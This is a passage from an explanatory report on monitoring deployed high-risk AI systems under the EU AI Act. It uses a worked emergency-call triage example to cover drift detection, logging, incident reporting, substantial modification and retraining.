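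The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients' demographics. That is encouraging, because software can count missing inputs immediately. But the study covers only four systems at one organisation, and demographics may have mattered little there because they changed little. The associations also don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

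Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, ran a model built with 2016 and 2017 data on 455,496 later visits to an Australian emergency department. The stability index for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023, but the average AUC was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 in the original data. Calibration worsened as the average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the error in the predicted number of beds grew from almost zero to 7.4 a day. A hospital that used the model to plan beds would have missed this decline if it had monitored only the AUC.

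*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found the same pattern in US surveys on severe tooth loss. Between 2016 and 2024, the AUC of an unchanged model fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were.

Some models keep performing well for much longer than others. In Hong Kong intensive care units, a model trained only on patients from 2008 still had an AUC of 0.852 for deaths among patients in 2018, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data, according to *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* tested models that predict which callers will hang up. Those trained on basic data from the earliest period had AUCs of 0.32 to 0.38 later on, worse than chance. The study links this to changes in the centre's organisation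 and staffing, which altered how the inputs related to hanging up.

These results don't support a standard expiry date for models. The signs of severe illness change little from decade to decade, while behaviour in a call centre depends on how the centre is run. An emergency-call system depends on both, so its provider can't assume that it will decline at the rate found in either study.

### What to record

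The monitoring plan should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the measurements and to see which declines would escape them. For the call system, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry for the call system |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 960 of 1,000 test calls caught, or 96% (95% interval: 94.6% to 97.0%); the centre's own baseline once available |
| Metric | Sensitivity, with false alarms and calibration reported beside it |
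| True outcome | Patient's condition at the time of the call, judged by a reviewer who can't see the system's mark |
| Subgroups | Age group; difficulty with the local language |
| Sampling | 100 random calls a day, whatever their mark; about 5 are life-threatening |
| Delay in outcomes | Two weeks |
| Alarm threshold | Running score of 20, or a stability index above 0.1 that chance can't explain: reviewers label more calls |
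| Action threshold | Running score of 50: the provider decides whether the stated limit still holds |
| Smallest decline it can detect | From 96% to 92% within 52 days, including the delay |
| Same, for callers with language difficulties | From 80% to 70%, after about 110 labelled calls, or 220 days plus the delay |

Separate thresholds for alarm and action let the provider respond early without changing the system at every fluctuation. Under the same approximations as before, a running score of 20 would occur by chance about once a year, and a score of 50 less often than once every two years.

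The smallest detectable decline matters most when the charts show no sign of a problem. At this sampling rate, a fall from 96% to 95% would take 512 days to detect, and the system would miss about 250 additional emergencies in that time. If the provider considers that unacceptable, it has to pay for more reviews. Checking 300 calls a day instead of 100 would shorten the wait to about 170 days.

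## What must be monitored and logged after release, and who holds the data?

The provider of the emergency-call system can notice a fall in sensitivity from 96% to 92% within 52 days only if someone reviews 100 random calls a day and checks them against the patients' diagnoses. The provider usually has neither the recordings, which the control centre holds, nor the diagnoses, which hospitals hold. Article 72 of the AI Act nevertheless makes the provider responsible for the analysis.

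### What Article 72 requires

Under the amended text in *Article 72*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider that only waits for complaints doesn't meet this requirement. In the example, it would also learn very little, because a family whose father died waiting for an ambulance rarely knows how software had marked the call.

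The analysis must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, so the provider must monitor more than sensitivity. If call-takers have stopped correcting the system's marks, human oversight has weakened even though the model performs as before. If half the calls now come over noisy lines, the instructions may no longer describe typical performance.

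Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the control centre buys software that positions ambulances and sends the nearest ones to calls marked as life-threatening. Callers marked "other" then wait longer. The call system still misses 2 emergencies a day, but each miss does more harm, and neither supplier would see this in its own data.

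The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before release and authorities can ask for it. The control centre has no general right to see the plan, so any task it gives the centre, such as reviewing calls, must also appear in the instructions for use or the contract.

### Why the template became voluntary

The original Act required the Commission to set a template for the monitoring plan in an implementing act, which would have made the template binding. The 2026 amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start. According to the amendment's recitals, harmonised conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and providers gain the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance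 is meant to preserve some clarity.

Article 72(4) lets makers of regulated products and some financial institutions build the required elements into monitoring they already run, "using the template". The recital describes the template as voluntary, so a medical-device maker can probably do without it, but the article is less clear about whether it is optional.

The case for flexibility is that uses differ in when, or whether, outcomes become known. A hospital learns within days whether a patient went to intensive care, a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and for an exam-scoring system there may never be a later outcome to compare with the scores. A single form for all uses would have many empty fields. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), also lists dependence on the use case as a barrier to standard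 monitoring tools.

But participants in the workshops behind that report complained just as much about the lack of standards for judging monitoring. If one supplier of call systems reports missed emergencies and another reports only AUC, an authority can't tell which system has declined more. Free choice also lets a provider write a plan that will never find a problem. A few compulsory fields would have prevented most of this without forcing every sector into the same form: the metric, the source of the true outcome, the delay, and the smallest decline the plan can detect. The last would be the most useful because it exposes a weak plan in any sector. The Commission can still put these fields in the voluntary template, and authorities can ask providers why they left any out.

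### What the logs have to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the deployer and post-market monitoring by the provider. The Act sets minimum contents for the records, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

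Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26(6) sets out the deployer's. Who controls the logs depends on how the system is installed. If the call system runs on the control centre's own servers, the centre may hold every log and the provider none.

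The draft standard prEN 18229-1 fills in some of the detail. The May 2026 version, available from the online standards shop iTeh, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and includes an expected change that does not happen. A call-taker's failure to react to "not assessed" within a set time would therefore count. The draft groups the events to log by purpose:

| Purpose of the record | Possible event in the call system |
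|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | A call marked "other" waits longer than the set time |
| Noticing a potential substantial modification | Someone changes the score threshold |
| Post-market monitoring | The system gives a call a score and a mark, with software version and noise level |
| Helping the deployer monitor | A call-taker moves a call up the queue |

The provider also has to decide how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Death is irreversible, so keeping logs for six months would probably be too short for the call system. Longer retention would help the family that asks two years later whether a call fell outside a stated limit, though data protection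 law still requires a reason for keeping personal data that long.

A separate clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log. With the calls from crash sensors, for example, nobody would have thought to record whether a human voice was present until monitoring revealed that the system gave silent automatic calls low scores. Once the provider knows this, it should start logging whether a voice is present, since otherwise it can't count how often the problem recurs.

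The draft European standard builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, an earlier draft of the international standard calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final in June. The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027.

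*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and error messages is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures arise from unclear roles or poor oversight. A log might show that the system marked a call "other" and that nobody changed the mark, but not whether the call-taker agreed, was busy, or never looked at the screen. The provider could record when the mark appeared and ask call-takers to give a reason with one touch whenever they override it. Recording more detail than that could lead call-takers to stop overriding the system if they expect managers to examine every override.

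### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the control centre to use the system according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor its operation. If the centre controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. "Where relevant", it must also inform the provider for the provider's monitoring.

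Many deployers seem unprepared for this. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser to companies that use high-risk systems describes a common belief that such evidence is "the vendor's job". This is only one practitioner's experience, but the mistake is plausible because many of the Act's duties fall on providers.

If the centre has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The decision to suspend can be hard. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 93%. The system then misses 3.5 emergencies a day, more than the provider's maximum of 3, but call-takers working alone would miss 4. Suspending the system would lead to about 180 more missed emergencies a year.

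Under product-safety law, a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The centre could argue that the risk is reasonable if the system performs better than the alternative. The provider's own criterion weakens that argument because it allowed no more than 3 misses, regardless of how well call-takers perform. Article 26 has no express exception for cases where suspending the system does more harm than continuing to use it. The centre and the provider should therefore agree in advance how they will assess the risk and what will replace the system if the centre switches it off.

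### The provider owes the analysis, but others hold the data

| What the provider needs | Who usually holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, marks, software version | Whoever runs the servers | Access depends on the contract |
| Recordings | Control centre | Health data and confidentiality |
| Call-takers' changes to the queue | Control centre, in its dispatch software | Data about staff, in another supplier's format |
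| Diagnoses and deaths | Hospitals and registries | Medical confidentiality; no contract with the provider |

Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider. Neither article clearly requires a control centre to hand over recordings. The amended Article 2(7) confirms that EU data protection and confidentiality law still applies, so the monitoring duty doesn't override it.

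A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so the article doesn't solve the access problem. A control centre could use Article 4a to check whether the system misses more emergencies among a minority, but it would need a different legal basis to send individual records to the provider.

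The problem also exists outside Europe. Rao and colleagues describe activity logs that companies can't share, either because the law requires consent or because of promises to business customers. They also warn that times and other details can identify people even in records without names. A neighbour who remembers exactly when the ambulance came, for instance, might recognise the record of an emergency call.

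#### Contracts

A contract can specify which data the control centre sends, how often, and what happens if it doesn't. It can also require the provider to store the data securely and delete it, two conditions that the draft ISO/IEC 24970 sets for third-party access to logs. A contract is the simplest way for the provider to get scores, marks and software versions. But it can't authorise a transfer that data protection law forbids, and it doesn't bind the hospitals. A provider might also end up with a different definition of a missed emergency for each customer unless it insists on the same terms for all.

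#### Local analysis

The provider can instead send its analysis software to the control centre, which runs the software on its own data and returns only totals. To calculate sensitivity, the provider needs only the number of emergencies the reviewers found and how many of those the system had caught. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* studies the feasibility of a related approach for radiology and finds that monitoring there often depends on informal feedback and occasional audits.

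Combining totals from several centres lets the provider detect small declines much sooner. One centre that labels 5 emergencies a day needs 136 days to detect a fall in sensitivity from 96% to 94%, while twenty such centres together need 7, plus the delay before outcomes are known. This works only if the decline affects all of them. If sensitivity fell to 80% at one centre and stayed at 96% at the others, the combined figure would still be 95.2%, so the provider also has to examine each centre separately.

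A weakness of local analysis is that the provider can't tell from totals what caused a decline. A provider that learns of 12 missed emergencies still doesn't know whether the callers were whispering or the phone system had changed. A very small total, such as one missed call from one village in one week, can also identify someone.

#### Sampled review

Reviewers can examine a random sample in detail. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when software clears X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should later read a random selection of the images it called normal. According to the paper, incident reports alone are probably not enough because people rarely file them for medical devices.

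At six minutes per call, reviewing 100 calls a day would take ten hours, or 70 hours a week, which is about two full-time jobs. The system misses two emergencies a day and the reviewers check a tenth of all calls, so they would find only about one missed emergency every five days. That is enough to estimate sensitivity over time but provides few examples to learn from.

For the call system, a combination seems best. A contract would require the control centre to review the sample and calculate the totals. The provider's clinicians would listen to the missed calls at the centre, under its confidentiality rules, so that no recording leaves the building. They would still need legal authority to listen, but the centre would disclose far less than if it sent out all the recordings.

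### When a failure becomes a serious incident

Monitoring finds patterns, while Article 73 deals with individual events. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines for the provider's report:

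| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement (a breach affecting people in several Member States), or the disruption of critical infrastructure described above | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

These are maximum periods. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

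The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. In practice, it should save the software version, settings and logs before trying a fix. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law already covers injuries and deaths.

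The Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. Its September 2025 draft appears never to have been finalized, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) noted that it still contained many placeholders. The draft's interpretations could therefore change.

In that draft, the European Commission proposes that an incident caused the harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred. Indirect causes count, such as a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, but unexpected errors by users don't. Under the draft, deployers would have 24 hours to inform the provider, and would take over the reporting duties if the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours.

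"Probably" is a hard standard to meet for emergency calls. Suppose the system marks a cardiac arrest as "other", and the delay reduces the caller's chance of survival from 30% to 10%. Among 100 such callers, 90 die, and 20 of them would have lived with a prompt ambulance. For any one death, the chance that the delay caused it is 20 in 90, or 22%. If reporting required a probability above 50%, the provider would report none of the 90 deaths, even though the system's errors caused 20 of them. The Act's wording sets a lower threshold, and a provider that knows of a 22% chance should report the death because it has good reason to suspect a link.

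### Does a gradual decline ever count?

The draft guidance lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and a malfunction includes failing to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. A slow fall in accuracy from 96% to 92% would therefore be a malfunction. It becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four results, so the provider reports the harm to particular people and not the trend.

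That makes a decline in sensitivity easy to overlook. If one missed emergency in ten ends in death or lasting injury (an invented rate), the system causes up to 73 such cases a year at 96% sensitivity and 146 at 92%. The draft also lists misclassifications as incidents, so even cases that occur while sensitivity is at the declared 96% would seem reportable. But if the provider discovers only a tenth of the cases, it files about 7 reports in a year before the decline and 15 in a year after it, a difference that chance alone could produce.

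EU medical-device law separately requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. Article 73 has no equivalent, which leaves a gap for systems whose errors are harmful mainly when there are many of them. The provider must still act on a decline in performance that it finds through its own monitoring, but an authority might not hear of it until someone is seriously harmed.

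A decline that affects mainly one group might count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The draft would limit reports of such breaches to significant, large-scale interference, although that part of the Act's definition doesn't contain the word "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for seriousness more generally as vague. In the example, callers who speak the local language with difficulty make 5 of the 50 life-threatening calls a day, and a provider could plausibly argue either way about whether a decline affecting them must be reported.

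### What monitoring looks like in practice

The best evidence on incident reports comes from the United States, where medical devices have had a reporting system for decades. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. The reports were highly concentrated, with a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounting for most of them. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its own breakdown doesn't support this figure, since the four largest product categories account for only 776 reports, or 82%.

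Many of the reports lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions. Only two concern deaths, and nothing in the text of either report suggests that the device was responsible. The form has no suitable category for a model that performs worse because its patients have changed. Babic and colleagues caution that a device with many reports isn't necessarily a bad one, since its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people used each device. For the same reasons, the absence of reports for most devices is weak evidence that they are safe.

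Routine monitoring by hospitals is patchy too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those had no continuous drift detection. In the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions used improvised methods, and one clinical informatics specialist recalled that nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier.

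The NIST report covers more sectors but contains fewer measurements. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops that included about 200 outside experts. Participants named missing standards, restricted access to data, cost, scarce staff and commercial pressure as obstacles to monitoring. They also didn't know where to report unusual model behaviour. The report concentrates on generative AI and collects opinions, so it can't show how many organisations monitor well.

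None of these sources tests the EU's requirement that providers actively look for problems, but they suggest that incident reports are a poor substitute for such monitoring.

### A one-page monitoring plan

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends setting indicators in advance and including override rates, response times and safety events as well as accuracy. The plan below does this for the call system and includes the calculated statistical thresholds.

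| Item | Plan for the call system |
|---|---|
| Responsible people | Provider's head of safety; control centre's quality manager |
| Questions | Has sensitivity fallen? Do false alarms delay the queue? Do the stated limits still hold? Do call-takers still correct the system? |
| Log for every call | Time, software version, threshold, score, mark, noise level, detector alarm, any change of priority by the call-taker |
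| True outcomes | Centre reviews 100 random calls a day; hospitals send diagnoses within two weeks |
| Subgroups | Age group; difficulty with the local language |
| Analysis | Centre calculates totals every week; provider examines them for each centre and for all centres together |
| Missed emergencies | Provider's clinicians listen at the centre; recordings stay there |
| Other AI systems | Suppliers of the noise filter and ambulance software announce updates; provider compares results before and after |
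| Response to decline | Running score of 20: more reviews. Running score of 50: provider decides whether the stated limit still holds |
| Suspension | If evidence points to sensitivity below 94%, centre and provider assess the same day whether the system presents a risk; if it does, the centre suspends use |
| Serious incidents | Centre informs provider immediately, within 24 hours at most; provider reports deaths within 10 days and other serious harm to health within 15 |
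| Retention | Logs for three years; recordings of reviewed calls until the review and any investigation end |
| Review of the plan | Every six months and after any change to the system or its surroundings |

The line on true outcomes is the most likely to fail, because it depends on hospitals that have no duty to the provider under the AI Act. If they refuse to share diagnoses, reviewers have to judge calls from the recordings alone. Reviewers will then tend to miss the same harmless-sounding emergencies as the system, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. Before release, the provider should either agree with the hospitals on access to diagnoses or state in the plan that its figures leave out emergencies nobody could recognise from the call.

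## When does a finding require a new limit, a corrected model or a new assessment?

Suppose the running score for the emergency-call system reaches 50, and the system has missed 13 of the last 190 labelled emergencies. Its measured sensitivity is 93.2%, with a 95% interval from 88.6% to 96.0%. The provider has to find the cause and choose a response, often before it knows how far performance has fallen.

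| Response | When it suits the call system | What the provider updates and sends |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Callers are younger, but sensitivity is the same in every age group | Reasons, data and the name of the person who decided go into the risk management file; the centre needs nothing new |
| Narrower limit | Errors cluster in a condition that software or staff can recognise | Register, technical documentation and instructions; the centre gets the new limit before it takes effect |
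| New control | Call-takers have stopped correcting wrong marks | Risk analysis and instructions; the centre gets training |
| Retraining | The model handles a new kind of call badly, and recordings of such calls exist | Test report, declared figures and version record; the centre gets new instructions with the new version |
| Suspension | The risk may be unacceptable and nobody knows the cause | Reason and conditions for restarting; the centre gets a procedure for working without the system |
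| Withdrawal | Every copy has the fault, so no new customer should receive one | Record of the decision; existing customers get a warning and a separate instruction |
| Recall | No correction is in sight | Record of the decision; every centre gets an order to disable the system |

Under the AI Act, withdrawal stops further supply of a system but leaves installed copies running, so it does not protect people who call a centre that already uses the software. A recall takes the system out of service, which for software can mean disabling it remotely. The provider can also combine responses, for example by narrowing the limit immediately and retraining the model over the following months.

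### The duty to correct

Under Article 20, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't comply must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk as defined in product-safety law, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk and inform the market surveillance authority.

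The provider's own criteria help show when compliance has failed. At 95% sensitivity, the call system would miss 2.5 emergencies a day, which is within the accepted maximum of 3, but the provider would have to correct the instructions because they declare 96%. At 93%, the system would miss 3.5 a day, which exceeds the maximum, so the provider could no longer call the residual risk acceptable by its own standard.

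"Reason to consider" requires less than proof. If the true sensitivity were 92%, the provider would need roughly 700 labelled emergencies before the whole 95% interval lay below 94%. Labelling 5 a day, it would need about 140 days, and in that time the system would miss about 280 more emergencies than it would at 96%. A provider that waited that long would find it hard to argue that it acted immediately.

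The duty to inform also covers centres other than the one that found the problem. If twenty centres use the same version, a fault in the model probably affects them all, whereas a fault in one centre's telephone exchange may not. Until the provider knows the source of the fault, it should warn all twenty.

### When a change creates a new system

Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment when a correction substantially modifies the system, even if only the current deployer will go on using it. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

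The European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader than the article it accompanies, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any software update may affect accuracy, so a provider that followed the recital literally would reassess constantly. Recitals guide interpretation but can't override the article, which requires that compliance "is affected".

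The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification is unclear about improvements. Retraining a model so that it catches 97% of emergencies instead of 96% affects its accuracy, but for the better. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a regulation think tank, calls the definition "direction-neutral", since a modification might even take a system out of the high-risk category. The paper also describes the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, where the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. By that test, a pure improvement would not be substantial. This seems the better reading, because a law meant to reduce risk should not penalise a correction that reduces it.

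For a new assessment, as CERRE notes, the Blue Guide lets manufacturers reuse existing tests and documents for aspects that the change doesn't affect. This helps if the provider redesigns the call-taker's screen, but much less if it retrains the model, because every performance figure came from the old model.

The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act. *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows no deadline for them, although it sets one for guidelines on combining the Act with product law. According to CERRE, the guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026. In July, the Commission published non-binding guidance on the same term in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). That law's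 definition has a similar structure to the AI Act's. CERRE reports that a question in the earlier draft of this guidance was whether an update brought risks that the original assessment had not anticipated. AI providers can use this question too, though the guidance deals only with cybersecurity.

### Which changes can a provider plan in advance?

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

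The exception doesn't clearly cover the call system, because engineers retrain it and release a new version instead of letting it adapt automatically. The provider can rely on the definition of substantial modification instead, which excludes planned changes. The exception still has a function under this reading, because it makes clear that a provider can plan a range of changes without choosing each one. Its existence therefore needn't mean that legislators meant to reserve advance planning for systems that learn by themselves. It would also be odd to treat a change that engineers test before release more strictly than one that happens unattended. CERRE likewise considers an update under a declared change plan likely to fall outside the definition. A careful provider should still document planned retraining as thoroughly as the exception requires.

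The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column applies them to the call system:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the call system |
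|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retraining at most once a year on recent calls; same model design, inputs, outputs and language |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | At least 955 catches on 1,000 new test calls; no more false alarms than before; results by noise level and group of callers; a silent trial before release |
| Assessment of their impact | New kinds of error, extra work for call-takers, effects on the software that positions ambulances |

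The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each listed change without another marketing submission. A change outside the plan may still need one, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications. This shows that the agency accepts such plans, but there appears to be little public evidence on whether updates made under them have helped patients.

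The main difference from the EU is that an FDA reviewer can reject a plan that is too vague, whereas the provider of the call system assesses its own. The provider could write "the model may be retrained when necessary" and later claim to have planned every change. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A plan without data sources, pass marks and limits shouldn't count as foreseeing a change, because nobody could have assessed the change's risks, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be.

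### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's obligations, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that bought a tool to rank outside applicants. Its HR department then uses the tool to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the department would be making a substantial modification if it only changed the scoring weights and the cut-off through a menu the vendor supplied.

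For the call system, the answer should depend on what the provider tested. If the menu offers five thresholds and the provider tested all five, a control centre that chooses one of them is using a foreseen setting. If a technician edits a configuration file to set a sixth, nobody knows how many emergencies the system will miss, and the centre may have become the provider without realising it. The simplest protection is a menu that accepts only tested values.

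According to CERRE, the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider could therefore keep publishing figures that no longer apply to the system a centre is using. A contract can require notice of modifications, and if every threshold change is logged, a provider with access to the logs can check for those changes.

Substantial modification also decides when an older system loses its exemption from the Act. Article 111(2) refers to significant changes in design, which the European Commission's *Recital 177* equates in substance with substantial modification. The recital also mentions changes of intended purpose, which the article omits, so it is unclear whether an old system keeps its exemption when a deployer puts it to a new high-risk use without redesigning it.

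Planned changes raise a further problem for systems released before the rules apply. Such a system may never have had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider has no assessment where it could have planned changes. On a strict reading, even long-scheduled retraining could end the exemption if it affects compliance. A provider might argue that an equivalent plan in its own records should count, but nothing in the article guarantees that.

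### What retraining can break

Retraining can restore performance. In the study of seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri and colleagues updated their model when monitoring detected a shift, which improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a retrained model that is better on average can still fail on cases the previous version handled correctly. Image recognition researchers call these failures "negative flips".

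In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues used more data to retrain models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The more accurate versions made new errors on cases the old ones had got right. In an experiment in which people decided when to trust an AI's advice, an update that improved the AI could make the person and the AI perform worse together, because people had learned where the old version was reliable. Call-takers also learn which marks to trust, so an update could affect them in the same way, but the experiment used a simplified task and can't show how large the effect would be in a control centre.

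A comparison on the same calls shows what an average conceals. Suppose the provider runs the old and new versions on its 1,000 emergency recordings:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version caught (960)** | 940 | 20 |
| **Old version missed (40)** | 26 | 14 |

The new version catches 966 of the 1,000 calls (96.6%), 6 more than the old version. Only the 46 calls on which the versions disagree matter for the comparison. The new version catches 26 of these and misses the other 20, which the old version caught. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost half the time, so the test doesn't show an improvement. But if 15 of the 20 new misses are calls from children, the provider has a new weakness to correct or document before release.

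Retraining also makes much of the old evidence obsolete. A score of 0.7 may no longer correspond to the same risk, so the provider has to check the threshold. The provider also has to recalibrate any detector that measures distances inside the network, because retraining changes those distances. The figures of 98% on clear lines and 88% on noisy ones describe the old version, and the running score needs a new baseline. The list of hazards and the test plan mostly remain useful.

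The provider can reuse the old recordings if it kept them out of training, and they are good for finding negative flips. They are less suitable for estimating current performance because they predate whatever change made retraining necessary. If the provider repeatedly uses them to choose between versions, it will also tend to choose one that happens to suit those 1,000 calls. It therefore also needs new test calls.

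In a silent trial, both versions of the model score every live call, but call-takers see only the old version's mark. If the versions disagree on 30 of the 1,000 daily calls, reviewers can compare their sensitivity by checking only those 30. They still need a random sample of calls to estimate how many emergencies both versions miss.

Other software may depend on the scores too. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's risk score sets the alarm thresholds of another. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, even though it has not changed. The control centre could have the same problem with its ambulance software, so the provider should warn the supplier of that software before changing the scores.

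### Three changes to the call system

The provider considers three changes: retraining the same design on recent calls, adding a language, and handing over more noisy calls after a decline.

| | Retraining | Another language | More noisy calls handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | Stays if new tests support it | New language gets its own figures and limits | Rises from 10 to 15 decibels |
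| Risk management file | New test results, baseline and detector settings | New hazards, criteria and tests | Cause of the decline, reasons and effect on workload |
| New conformity assessment | No, if planned and within the plan | Yes, unless planned in detail | Probably not |
| Unclear in law | Whether planning covers manual retraining | Whether a wider use within one category changes the purpose | Whether narrower conditions change the purpose |

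#### Retraining on recent calls

If the provider did not plan the retraining, the test results determine whether it is a substantial change. A version that meets every original criterion, including those for particular groups, can reasonably count as maintenance. CERRE raises the harder case of routine retraining that shifts performance slightly across demographic groups. If sensitivity for people who speak the local language with difficulty fell from 80% to 75% while overall sensitivity rose, the risk to them would have increased, and the provider should treat the change as substantial.

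#### Adding a language

The tests covered only the local language, and the system passes calls in other languages to call-takers. The provider now wants the system to sort calls in a second language too.

The provider should carry out a new assessment unless the first one already set out the new language, the test data and the pass mark. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific conditions of use, and the provider assessed the system for one language. The new language also creates new hazards, such as callers who switch languages in mid-sentence. However, CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a use expands within a single Annex III category, and one could argue that the system's purpose hasn't changed because it would still sort emergency calls.

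For this system the provider conducts the assessment itself, so most of the work is testing that it would have to do anyway. If 2 of a centre's 50 daily emergencies are reported in the new language, that centre would take 500 days to record 1,000 of them. If the provider trains a single model on both languages, it must also repeat the tests for the first language.

#### Handing over more noisy calls

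The system already shows "not assessed" when speech is less than 10 decibels louder than the background. Suppose a new telephone exchange reduces sensitivity to 80% for calls in which speech is 10 to 15 decibels louder. These calls include 5 of the 50 daily emergencies, so the system misses 1 of these 5 a day. Overall sensitivity is still 94.2%, above the required 94%, so checking only the overall figure would not reveal the problem.

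If the provider raises the limit to 15 decibels and call-takers catch 92% of these emergencies despite the noise, they will miss 0.4 a day, or about 220 fewer a year. Calls without a mark would also rise from about 200 to 300 a day if non-urgent calls are equally noisy.

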